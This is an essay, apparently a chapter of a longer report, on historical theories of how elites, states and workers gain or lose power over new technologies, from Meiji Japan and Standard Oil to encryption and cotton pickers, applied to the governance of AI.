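Until the 1850s the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, kept Japan's foreign trade to a minimum. They mainly worried about the daimyo, regional lords with their own armies, who might have grown stronger through new trade and industry. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War and an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japanese leaders concluded that a country without modern industry and weapons would soon take orders from foreigners.

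The shogunate began to modernise but fell in 1868. The Meiji government that replaced it, ruling in the emperor's name, went much further. Acemoglu and Robinson stress how carefully the new rulers guarded their position. The new government stripped the daimyo of power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to it, and adopted a constitution on the Prussian model with an upper house mostly for the elite.

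Japan therefore supports the idea that foreign threats make rulers accept change, but the incumbents who first accepted it still lost power. It is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody can credibly compensate a fallen elite. When the new government abolished the daimyo's domains in 1871, it let the former lords keep a personal income worth about a tenth of the old revenue, and later exchanged this for government bonds. It may have done so because it still feared them, or because it wanted their capital for its new banks and railways.

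### Arno Mayer and the old regime

The historian Arno Mayer extended the argument about absorption to nearly all of Europe in *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981). He thought historians had paid too much attention to factories and financiers. In his account, land was still the largest form of wealth in most countries until 1914, and nobles still dominated the courts, the officer corps, the diplomatic service and the upper houses of parliament. Rich industrialists tried to join the nobility rather than overthrow it. They bought estates, applied for titles, sent their sons to aristocratic schools and married their daughters to noblemen. Mayer believed the old elites' rule ended only after two world wars had stripped them of power and property.

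If Mayer is right, industrial wealth coexisted with aristocratic government for a couple of generations, and the political change Marx expected "sooner or later" came fairly late. Mayer's economic claim fits Russia better than Germany, where industrial output per head grew more than fivefold between 1860 and 1913. The Junkers kept their posts even though Germany was no longer mainly a farming country, which makes their survival more impressive and harder to reconcile with the view that power follows the productive asset.

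Absorption is also hard to interpret. A steel magnate who bought a castle might have been adopting the nobility's politics, or he might just have wanted a grand house. A count on the board of a mining company might have been using industry to preserve his family's position, or he might have become a businessman with a title. Counting marriages and estates cannot settle which side changed the other, but the German grain tariffs are good evidence that landowners still got much of what they wanted.

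### Can anyone tell beforehand who is secure?

No one can directly measure a ruler's security (μ), and in the historical cases Acemoglu and Robinson mostly inferred it after they knew what the ruler had done. Russia's defeat in Crimea supposedly made the tsar less secure, and he built railways, while the alliance with industry made the Junkers more secure, and they accepted railways too. Both cases fit the model because it predicts that very secure and very insecure rulers will innovate, but this means that either a rise or a fall in security can explain the same change of policy.

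China and the Ottoman Empire show the problem most clearly. Many people thought their rulers were extremely entrenched, yet both countries were slow to industrialise. The 2002 paper argued that these rulers were actually insecure. Ottoman soldiers and clerics deposed Sultan Selim III in 1807 after he tried to reform the army and taxes, and China's Qing emperors were foreign conquerors who faced frequent disorder. That may well be true, but if the rulers had built railways, their long unbroken rule would have made them look secure. The published article left out both cases and moved Japan from the countries that industrialised rapidly to those that lagged.

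Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complained more broadly that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", because the elite buys off its opponents in some and revolution decides the outcome in others. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves called their historical readings "necessarily speculative" and asked for proper statistical tests.

*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) compares political competition with economic reform in 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. Its results strongly support the model's prediction that governments facing a middling level of competition reform least. This is the best answer to the charge that the model only explains events in hindsight, because the test required measuring political competition separately from the reforms. However, it covers market reforms, which a government can usually enact or refuse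 by itself, while a technology can also spread through smuggling, imitation or private use.

Rulers' own statements also help. Francis I gave his reason for refusing the railway at the time, so nobody had to infer it from the outcome. The simpler version of the model in Acemoglu's lecture relies on this kind of evidence. It uses only the elite's chance of losing power if it lets the technology in, so it requires no general measure of entrenchment.

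Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite earns 10 a year. If it accepts a new technology, it will earn 12 a year while in power, but after the first year it faces a single 30 percent chance of losing power and earning 4 a year from then on. If it values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, refusing is worth 100 in total and accepting is worth 98.4, so it refuses. An elite that cared sufficiently less about the future would accept. Long-sighted rulers are more likely to block because they put more weight on the years they might spend out of power.

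An elite can also accept the technology in a form it controls, for instance by giving the licences to its friends or adding surveillance. Suppose this version brings in only 11 a year but cuts the risk of losing power to 10 percent. Its total value is then 103.7, more than either refusing or opening up. Acemoglu's example is Egypt, where generals became business owners. Meiji Japan, which favoured a few families, looks similar. Including this option makes the view more realistic, but it also makes outright blocking a poor test of the view, since rulers may permit a technology and still stifle much of what it could do.

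No version of the model handles a divided elite well. In the model one ruler decides, but real governments include both people who expect to gain and people who expect to lose. Nicholas I and his finance minister disagreed about railways, and the Junkers and the steelmakers disagreed about much besides tariffs. Acemoglu and Robinson admitted that German security came from a coalition and that they had no theory of how coalitions form. The lecture still treats the rich elite as one group. This may be the more serious weakness for AI, because governments, security agencies, chip suppliers and frontier AI companies already have power and want different things.

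### What incumbents would do about AI

If incumbents decide, the governments and large firms that were powerful before AI will still make most of the important decisions about it. They will welcome AI where they feel secure or face strong rivals, and obstruct it where it threatens their position. The United States and China each see the other as a dangerous competitor, so fear of disruption at home would not lead either to hold AI back for long. A government has the most reason to obstruct AI if it is only partly secure, has no such rival, and keeps control by limiting what people read or how they organise.

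The size of the gain probably makes outright bans less likely, since a ban would give up a large increase in output. But the model assumes the ruler can tax that gain, and a government whose citizens use AI from foreign companies may collect little of the profit while still facing the political disruption. For that government α is small and γ may be large, which is the combination most likely to produce blocking. Countries without AI companies of their own might therefore restrict AI more than countries that have them, even if their people would benefit just as much.

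The model fits companies less well, though the idea behind it came from studying them. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. A bank or publisher that fears AI cannot forbid it, so it would have to ask courts or lawmakers for help. A large firm that feels safe would more likely buy and use the technology. Either way, the elite that accepted a controlled version of the technology is probably the better guide to what will happen, because incumbents can use licences, procurement and partnerships to get AI in a form that leaves them in charge.

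Acemoglu thinks AI may be a "critical juncture", a period of disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions can grow into large ones. He also expects power to influence which kinds of AI get built, such as whether companies focus on replacing workers or making them more productive. On that reasoning, similar technology could strengthen existing rulers in one country and help unseat them in another. To test this without hindsight, researchers would have to rate how secure each government's hold on power is, using election margins or the frequency of coups, before looking at its AI policy.

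## The view that the state takes control in the end

Some nineteenth-century rulers tried to keep new industries out, but American governments usually let them grow and confronted their owners decades later. On this view, the delay matters less than the state's eventual control, because even the richest owner depends on the state for courts, police and contract enforcement, and the state can change the terms on which it provides them.

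Jade Leung applied this kind of reasoning to AI in her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* She modelled how governments, companies and researchers compete over certain technologies as these mature. She tested the model on three American industries and then used it to predict the politics of AI.

### A model of strategic technologies

Economists call a technology "general purpose" if it has an unusually broad and deep effect on the economy, as electricity and computers did. Leung calls such a technology strategic if it could also create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Each part of her definition gives one of her three actors a reason to take part. Firms can profit directly from developing the technology. The state gets involved because the technology has military uses or could endanger the public. Researchers stay involved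 because its many uses keep raising new problems.

This definition limited her to cases where the state would get involved, since she wrote that security relevance "guarantees the involvement of the state". Her cases can therefore show how hard governments push and whether they succeed, but not how often they step in.

Leung rated seven technologies and chose the three with the highest overall scores: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because its uses were too narrow, although it may be the clearest American example of state control. She also left out microprocessors, whose security relevance she rated low. Three years later, the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds.

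In her model, the state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom she defines as people working in universities and non-profit institutions, want to do research and publish it openly. All three actors' goals stay the same over time, but four other things change. Each can be a resource or a constraint for an actor.

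| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for research | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint throughout, because someone else pays |
| Capacity to innovate | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Law | Resource, growing | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening |
| Public concern | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening | Resource throughout |

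These changes happen over three phases:

1. **Emergence and promise.** Scientists make the basic discoveries, mostly with public money, because private investors find the work too risky.
2. **Commercialisation and proliferation.** Start-ups and larger firms turn the discoveries into products and sell them around the world. Armed forces take an interest, other countries catch up, and people begin to worry about misuse.
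3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few firms come to dominate. Often after a sudden shock, such as an accident or an attack, the public becomes alarmed and the government passes stricter laws.

As the technology matures, the state's own laboratories fall behind those of firms, so the state needs firms more. It also tries harder to stop them from selling to foreign rivals, so a government may be a company's customer and its opponent in the same year. The model predicts how intense these conflicts become but not who wins them, so evidence that the state takes control in the end has to come from the cases.

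### Satellites, genes and codes

The state had the strongest hold on aerospace. It started the industry for military reasons during the Cold War, paid for much of the research, and remained its most important customer. Even newer companies such as SpaceX compete for government contracts. The main dispute came in the 1990s, when satellite makers wanted to do business in China and Washington feared that Chinese missile builders would learn from them. The government tightened its export rules, and Leung concluded from the "quiet submission" of the manufacturers Loral and Hughes that the state had won.

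Biotechnology began in universities, with public money but little military direction. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a living organism made by genetic engineering could be patented, and private spending on research soon far exceeded the government's. After someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in September 2001, new laws restricted who could handle dangerous microbes and placed particular limits on foreign researchers. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, raised its biodefence spending from $53 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2007. The new rules applied mainly to laboratories and scientists, so the case is better evidence of state control over research than over companies.

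In cryptography, the science of secret codes, the state began with a near monopoly and lost it.

The three histories fit the model only in part. In all three, research money moved from the state to firms, and the government tried to limit the spread of the technology. But cryptography was the only case in which the public turned on firms for working with the government, and biotechnology was the only one in which researchers clashed with firms over ethics. Leung traced some of the differences to whether a technology began as military or civilian, and how much the industry relied on government orders.

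That last point makes the lesson harder to extend to AI. She found the state most powerful where it bought much of what the industry made, but AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. The thesis cites a government report which found that leading innovative American companies got less than 2 percent of their sales from defence contracts in 2016. If the state's hold over satellite makers came from its buying power, its hold over AI companies will be weaker, at least until defence orders make up a much larger share of their income.

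### The predictions of 2019

Leung made three main predictions about American AI:

- The state would use its lawmaking power, and export controls in particular, to stop AI technology, knowledge and skilled people from reaching rivals, above all China. She expected some success, but thought controls would work poorly on software and would anger both firms and scientists.
- Firms would divide into those willing to sell to the armed forces and those that refused. The willing ones would mostly be companies the public rarely noticed, including established defence contractors.
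- Researchers would lose influence as firms came to control more of the money and the innovation. Laws passed for national security would also limit their travel and what they could publish.

The third prediction ran counter to news reports at the time. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then let its contract lapse. But Leung pointed out that staff protests at Amazon and Microsoft over work for the US immigration authorities had failed that year, and that a younger defence company, Anduril, had begun working on Maven after Google left.

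The Google evidence doesn't quite match her model, which defines researchers as people in universities and non-profit institutions. The protesters were employees, whose power comes from being hard to replace. University scientists could lose influence while the few hundred people who know how to train the best models gain it.

She called her forecasts deliberately conservative because they extend old patterns and leave out surprises. She also named ways AI could break the pattern. One company might become so rich that the state could not control it, rivalry with China might let the government direct the industry more firmly than before, or researchers might organise across borders around a shared mission.

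### Railways, oil and banking

American history also includes industries with far less to do with national security. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that innovators make the rules at first, because they understand the new technology best, and that government steps in when those rules start to harm the public. It also says that governments mostly regulated the effects of railways, such as freight rates and workers' safety, rather than the tracks and switches themselves.

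Governments sometimes sided with the magnates. In 1892, striking workers at Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, drove off 300 armed private detectives. The state's governor then sent 8,000 militiamen, who quickly broke the strike, as Prospect's *The new Gilded Age* (2026) recounts.

**Railways.** The first American railway to carry the public opened in 1830. By the 1870s, farmers and small merchants were complaining that railways gave large customers secret discounts and charged more for short trips on lines without competition than for long trips on lines with it. Illinois and other states passed laws to limit rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. It required reasonable, published rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce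 them.

Edwin Drake drilled his Pennsylvania oil well in 1859. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870 and controlled about 90 percent of American refining within about ten years. He praised "the idea of cooperation" between oil companies, railways and steelmakers, which in practice meant secret deals and buying out rivals. Congress banned such combinations in the Sherman Act of 1890. Ohio's highest court ordered Standard's Ohio company out of the group in 1892, but the group later reorganised under a company in New Jersey, where the laws were more favourable. The journalist Ida Tarbell published a damning history of the firm from 1902, and the federal government sued in 1906. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard into 34 companies. By then new oil fields had cut its share of refining to about two thirds. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received shares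 in all the successor companies, and the break-up made them richer.

J. Pierpont Morgan became powerful by raising money for railways and arranging mergers between industrial firms, not through any single invention. The United States had had no central bank since 1836. In October 1907, a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company set off a run on New York's trust companies, which took deposits but held few reserves. Morgan called the leading bankers together, decided which firms were worth saving, and made the others help to pay. His success alarmed many people because it showed how much depended on one private citizen. Congress created the Federal Reserve in December 1913, nine months after he died.

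| Industry | Start of the technology or crisis | Federal action | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1830, first public line | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 57 | Farmers' and merchants' complaints, and a court ruling against state laws |
| Oil | 1859, Drake's well | 1911, break-up of Standard Oil | 52 | Journalism, a federal investigation and a lawsuit |
| Banking | 1907, financial panic | 1913, Federal Reserve Act | 6 | The panic and Morgan's part in ending it |
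| Electricity | 1882, Edison's power station in New York | 1935, limits on holding companies | 53 | The Depression and the collapse of large utility groups |

The estimate that the state needs about fifty years to take control depends on the starting date. The delay was about thirty years if one counts from when Standard Oil came to dominate refining. The events that led the state to act are more consistent than the delays. In every case the owners had done much the same thing for years, and the government acted only after a scandal, a crash or a court ruling had made inaction hard to defend.

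### Electricity

Electricity shows that the state can control one part of an industry quickly and another very slowly. New York City responded to dangerous wiring within a few years. Thomas Edison opened his first power station there in 1882, and by the end of the decade overhead wires had killed several people in the city. After one especially public death in 1889, the city began to cut down dangerous lines. The companies went to court to stop it, and much of New York went back to gas and candles for a time, but the wires were eventually moved underground.

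Edison tried to use the fear of accidents against his competitors. His company used direct current, while its main rivals used alternating current, which could be sent much farther. He called for a ban on alternating current and warned that burying the wires would only move the deaths indoors. The campaign failed, but a less well-informed or more frightened legislature might have given him a monopoly on safety grounds.

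Insurance companies wrote much of the early electrical safety regime. New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881 and offered cheaper cover to buildings that followed them. Their work contributed to a national electrical code in 1897, which many cities and states later turned into law. Private firms can therefore write effective rules when they, as well as their customers, will pay for accidents.

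State control of prices and ownership took much longer. Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary and went on to run Chicago's electricity supply, proposed in 1898 that state commissions should set the industry's prices in return for protection from competition. He preferred this to price wars or city ownership of the power stations. New York and Wisconsin set up such commissions in 1907, and most other states followed.

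Insull and others then built groups that the commissions could not reach. They used holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, and stacked them on top of each other. Suppose a power company is worth 100, half paid for with bonds and half with voting shares:

1. Holding company A buys 26 of the 50 in voting shares, which gives it control. It raises the 26 by selling 13 in bonds and 13 in voting shares of its own.
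2. Holding company B buys 7 of A's 13 in voting shares, and raises the money in the same way, with 3.5 in bonds and 3.5 in voting shares.
3. One investor buys 2 of B's 3.5 in voting shares.

That investor now controls a company worth 100 with a stake of 2. The structure is also fragile. If all the bonds pay 5 percent and the power company earns 6 a year, it pays 2.5 to its bondholders and has 3.5 left for shareholders. Company A receives 1.82 of this, enough to cover its interest of 0.65. If earnings fall to 3, only 0.5 is left for shareholders and A receives 0.26, so it cannot pay that interest, though the power company is still sound.

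Much the same happened in the Depression. Insull's group collapsed in 1932 and ruined many thousands of small investors. By then a handful of groups controlled most of the country's private electricity supply. When Franklin Roosevelt proposed to break them up, the companies responded with one of the biggest lobbying campaigns the country had seen, including thousands of telegrams to Congress signed with the names of people who had never sent them. The Public Utility Holding Company Act still passed in 1935. It limited most groups to a single connected system, and federal officials broke up the big holding companies over the next two decades. Running for re-election in 1936, Roosevelt said that "new economic dynasties" had "reached out for control over government itself". Prospect quotes these words in its comparison with today's technology owners.

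Britain went further, but its experience shows that even thorough state control can be temporary. Parliament created a public board in 1926 to build a national grid, partly on the model of the BBC, the public broadcaster. The government took over the whole industry in 1948 and began to sell it in 1990. In the United States, Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005.

In three of the four American cases, the owners had grown beyond the reach of the state government trying to regulate them. Railways crossed state lines, Standard Oil moved to New Jersey, and the utility groups owned companies in many states. The federal government could step in because its authority covered every state. AI companies operate across national borders, and there is no world government to regulate them. The United States can still regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because they are American. Most other governments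 can regulate these companies only within their own markets, and they risk losing access to the technology if they regulate too strictly.

### Whose side the regulators were on

The historian Gabriel Kolko thought this record was misleading, because the regulated industries had often wanted the laws. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he argued that railway executives were the most important supporters of federal control. Competition kept driving down their rates. They formed agreements, called pools, to share out traffic or income, but members cheated and no court would enforce the deals. Kolko used the executives' letters and testimony to show that many hoped Washington would impose the order they could not achieve themselves. His best example is the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned secret discounts to big customers. The discounts had cost the railways a lot of money, and the Pennsylvania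 Railroad's lawyers helped draft the law.

An 1892 letter supports him. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", he wrote, while its supervision was almost nominal.

The economist George Stigler generalised the argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He thought industries seek regulation because only the state can force competitors to obey, which lets it keep newcomers out, fix prices and hold back substitutes. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will hardly notice. The regulator then serves the industry it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture.

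Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from railways. States with more lorries on farms tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railway journeys were long and lorries threatened the railways less. He also noted that the federal board regulating airlines had not admitted one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In an earlier study, he and Claire Friedland had compared electricity prices in states with and without commissions and found little sign that the commissions had lowered them.

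The capture argument also conflicts with some of the evidence. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools, which railway executives most wanted the government to enforce. Most railways also fought the Hepburn Act of 1906, which gave the commission power to set maximum rates, and the utility groups fought hard against the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. If the firms had controlled the process, they would not have lost these fights. Comparing a law with what the industry asked for beforehand often shows whether the industry captured the state or the state controlled the industry. Stigler's theory is weakest when an industry spent heavily against a law and lost.

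The railway commission restrained the railways in some periods and protected them in others. The courts stripped it of most of its power in the 1890s. After 1906 it became strict, and in 1911 it refused the big railways a general rise in rates. The historian Albro Martin later argued that this strictness deprived them of investment. In 1920 Congress told the commission to let the railways earn a fair return, and in 1935 it brought interstate lorries under the commission's control, which protected the railways and the established haulage firms from new rivals. In 1980 Congress removed many of the controls on both railways and lorries.

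Such swings might be expected if public anger leads to state control and organised lobbying leads to capture, because lobbying continues after the anger fades. They also make it hard to say who wins "in the end", since the answer would be different in 1911 and in 1950. AI companies would be most at risk in the years just after a disaster, and would have their best chance to reshape the rules in the quiet years that follow.

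### How the government lost control of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had little competition in the field. When university researchers and companies began to produce strong encryption, the government used arms export laws to limit its spread. American firms could sell strong products at home but usually only weak ones abroad. Many made a single weak product for both markets, which left Americans less secure too.

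In 1993 the Clinton administration tried another method, promoting the Clipper chip. The chip gave users strong encryption, but government agencies kept copies of the keys so that investigators with legal permission could listen in. Leung reports that 80 percent of the public opposed the chip in a 1994 poll. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a product with a back door for American spies, and researchers at AT&T found a way around the key-holding system. The Justice Department had agreed to buy about 9,000 devices to start the market, but fewer than 8,000 others were sold. A second version, with private firms holding the keys, also failed.

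Export controls lasted a little longer. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting e-mail in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued on free-speech grounds and won in two courts. The government loosened its rules in 1998 and much further in 2000. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States.

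The state lost for several reasons. Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, and foreign firms could supply what American ones could not. Researchers and companies disagreed about much else, but both opposed the controls. The government was also divided, and one of its advisory boards complained that the controls hurt American industry without stopping foreign production.

The government's defeat was only partial. Even critics of the controls accepted that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, and some firms quietly went on helping the government. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a secret programme called Bullrun, which the agency used to get around encryption that it could no longer restrict by law. The government lost its veto over the technology but kept some of the access that the veto was meant to secure.

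AI has features of both the satellite and the encryption cases. Once a developer publishes a trained model, governments cannot use export rules to undo its release. Advanced chips and data centres are physical, expensive and made by few suppliers, so governments can count them and license their sale. If encryption is a good guide, the state will find it much easier to control who can train the most capable models than who can use a published one.

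### The forecast for companies and researchers

If this view is right, governments will press AI companies to serve national security and will regulate them, first on exports and later on safety and market power. Companies that refuse to work with the armed forces will lose ground to others that agree. Researchers will have less say over what their employers build and less freedom to publish. Companies will often help write the rules and may capture the agencies that enforce them, but they will need the state's permission for things they once decided alone. A company that openly defied a government on a matter of national security for years without serious penalty would be evidence against this view.

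How quickly the state takes control probably depends on its reason for acting. The American government was involved in satellites and cryptography from the start because rivals could use them, but it took more than fifty years to deal with the economic power of the railways and utility groups. An AI company could therefore face strict export rules and heavy pressure to take defence contracts while remaining free to buy competitors, set its prices and spend as much as it liked on lobbying.

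## The view that power follows whoever is needed

A government strong enough to break up Standard Oil still needed railwaymen to run the trains, taxpayers to pay its officials and, in wartime, millions of men to fight. On this view, ordinary people won political rights because rulers and owners needed them. Their bargaining power rises when a technology makes more people necessary and falls when it makes them replaceable.

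Suppose a national coal strike would cost a government 500 and meeting the miners' demands would cost 200 (the numbers are invented). The government meets the demands. If imported oil can replace some of the coal, the cost of a strike falls in proportion, but meeting the demands is still cheaper until oil replaces 60 percent of the coal. Beyond that point the government refuses, and the miners get nothing. A group can therefore lose its bargaining power quite suddenly, after years in which little seemed to change.

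Being needed gives people power only if they can also refuse. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom tended to appear where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, because landlords then needed workers badly and had the most to gain from stopping them from leaving.

### Coal and oil

In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) traced this kind of power to the way coal moved. People once got most of their energy from fields, forests and rivers, which were too scattered for any group to cut off. By the late nineteenth century, whole countries depended on coal that came from a few regions along a small number of railway lines, canals and docks. The workers at those points could stop factories, trains and power stations hundreds of miles away.

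Coal miners used this power often. Between 1881 and 1905, American miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in the major industries, and their strikes lasted longer. They usually worked in pairs in underground chambers with little supervision, so they were used to making their own decisions and fought to keep that freedom. In 1889, strikes in the German coalfields helped persuade the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, to support labour reforms. The following March, about 260,000 coal workers in England and Wales walked out on the day his international conference on labour standards opened in Berlin. Mitchell argues that decades under the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage, in the hope of making workers less militant.

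Oil needs fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so its workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them, and pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. Oil is also easy to ship. Only about 15 percent of coal crossed a border in the twentieth century, compared with 60 to 80 percent of oil from the 1920s onwards. If a strike closed one oilfield, companies could send their tankers to another. After the Second World War, American planners put scarce steel and Marshall Plan money, meant for rebuilding Europe, into a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean. According to Mitchell, they did so partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

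Oil workers did strike, some of them very effectively. In 1948, Iraqi workers shut a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations along the pipeline. After two weeks, the company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and cut off their food. They set out to march to Baghdad, but the police stopped them and jailed their leaders. The strikers lost because the company and the government were willing to use force. The physical properties of oil cannot explain the defeat, since the strikers had found a point where they could stop the flow.

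Coal did not always bring democracy either. The historian Victor Seow studied the open-pit mine at Fushun in Manchuria, which Japan ran until 1945 and China ran afterwards. In a roundtable on his book, Spiro (2024), in *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance*, notes that Seow counted 26 major strikes there between 1914 and 1930, but that the managers learned to police their workers closely. Even in the United States, Elder (2025), in *Company Towns*, found that the coal industry held back the growth of local government in the eastern areas it dominated. Employers could therefore gain power over a county from the same industry that gave miners power over the nation's fuel.

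Mitchell's evidence is a narrative. High strike rates show that miners were willing to fight, but not that they caused the reforms. The British coal strikes of the 1970s and 1980s come closer to a test. In 1972, striking miners blocked deliveries to power stations and won a large pay rise. A second dispute, in 1974, led Prime Minister Edward Heath to call an election, which he lost. Margaret Thatcher's government later built up coal stocks and burned much more oil in power stations, and the miners lost the strike of 1984–85. But many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, so the union might have lost even without the extra oil.

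### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski applied similar reasoning to soldiers in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He defined the military participation ratio as the proportion of a population that the state uses for war. He expected societies to become more equal when this ratio was high, because rulers had to reward the many people they relied on. A state that could win with a few expensively equipped warriors had less reason to reward everyone else.

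*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to study what made large armies possible. Armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and smaller after about 1970, as guided missiles improved. The paper found no significant jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Before railways, soldiers had to live largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved.

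Onorato and colleagues then added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. Countries with more railway mobilised more people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. With these factors included, the two dates no longer had a significant effect of their own. A government planning a war might have built railways for that purpose, which would reverse cause and effect. But the researchers cite evidence that such governments mostly took over railways or influenced their routes, and seldom built more of them. They had no similar check for missiles, so that result is weaker.

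Mass armies seem to have had a large effect on taxes. Scheve and Stasavage's *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* compares twenty countries over two centuries. Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with Scheve, reports that no country had a top income tax rate above 10 percent before 1914. During and just after the First World War, some countries that raised mass armies had top rates above 70 percent.

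Many economists would have expected widening the vote to raise taxes on the rich, since the poor outnumber them. But The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book, reports that in 1900 top income tax rates were lower, on average, in countries where all men could vote than in countries where they could not. Rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* reached the same conclusion about inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. It compared the change in tax rates in countries that widened the vote or fought a mass war with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Mass war had a large effect on rates, but widening the vote had little.

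Voters therefore needed more than a majority to get heavy taxes on the rich, which is probably the best evidence for this view. However, Scheve and Stasavage think these taxes came from a public sense of fairness rather than from soldiers threatening to stop fighting. In their account, governments conscripted workers while owners of capital profited from war orders, and most people came to feel that the rich owed something in return. Even if nobody needed their labour, voters today could feel the same about owners of AI companies.

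Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that countries whose factories and buildings were severely damaged in war raised taxes on the rich much less, because politicians wanted investors to rebuild. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raised these taxes only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. Top rates fell in the later twentieth century, even though total tax revenue in the twenty countries rose from an average of 20 percent of national income in 1950 to 43 percent. Scheve and Stasavage expect no return to the earlier high rates, because precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary.

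The link between mass armies and the vote itself is weaker. Several countries, including Britain, widened the vote at the end of the First World War, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Norway gave it to all men in 1898, both without a mass war. Denmark gave women the vote in 1915 while neutral. Frenchwomen worked in munitions factories throughout the First World War but did not get the vote until 1944, and Russia conscripted millions of men without giving them much say in government. The Netherlands is harder to classify because it was neutral when it gave all men the vote in 1917, but had mobilised about 200,000 soldiers in case of invasion.

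### The cotton harvest and federal welfare

In the American South, workers gained federal help as employers stopped needing them. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie describe this in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999). Former slaveholding families had recovered much of their position after 1865, and they still needed many workers, above all at harvest. Planters offered loyal workers housing, credit, payment of medical bills, and some protection from the courts and from white violence. This was valuable to Black families, who had few enforceable rights, and it kept workers on the plantation until the cotton was harvested.

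A federal pension or relief payment would have given workers some of the same security without depending on the planter, so Southern congressmen had good reason to keep such programmes away from farm workers. Few Black people in the South could vote and the Democrats had little opposition there, so the same men kept winning re-election and rose by seniority to head the main committees, which gave them the power to block these programmes. The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm and domestic workers out of its old-age pensions. Southern members also helped to shut down the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor tenants.

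In 1944, a planter near Clarksdale, Mississippi, publicly demonstrated mechanical cotton pickers. By his figures, each machine did the work of about fifty people, and picking a bale cost $5.26 by machine and $39.41 by hand.

| Year | American cotton picked by machine | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Almost none | Social Security Act leaves out farm workers |
| 1950 | 8% | Old-age pensions extended to regularly employed farm workers |
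| 1964 | 78% | Economic Opportunity Act and Food Stamp Act |
| 1965 | 85% | Medicare and Medicaid; Voting Rights Act |
| 1966 | 88% | Minimum wage extended to some farm workers |

Alston and Ferrie argue that planters with machines no longer had to keep a large workforce and were often glad to see people leave for northern cities. The planters' representatives in Congress then stopped blocking federal welfare. One of them, Phil Landrum of Georgia, sponsored the Economic Opportunity Act in the House.

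The timing does not fit perfectly, because Congress extended pensions to many farm workers in 1950, when people still picked nearly all cotton by hand. Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, has argued that the original exclusion owed more to officials' worries about collecting contributions from farms and households than to southern pressure. The Democrats' landslide in 1964 also made southern votes less important. Wilbur Mills of Arkansas, who headed the House committee on taxation, had held up health insurance for the elderly for years but helped write Medicare after that election. Mechanisation probably weakened the opposition, but it is unlikely to have produced the new laws without the landslide and the civil rights movement.

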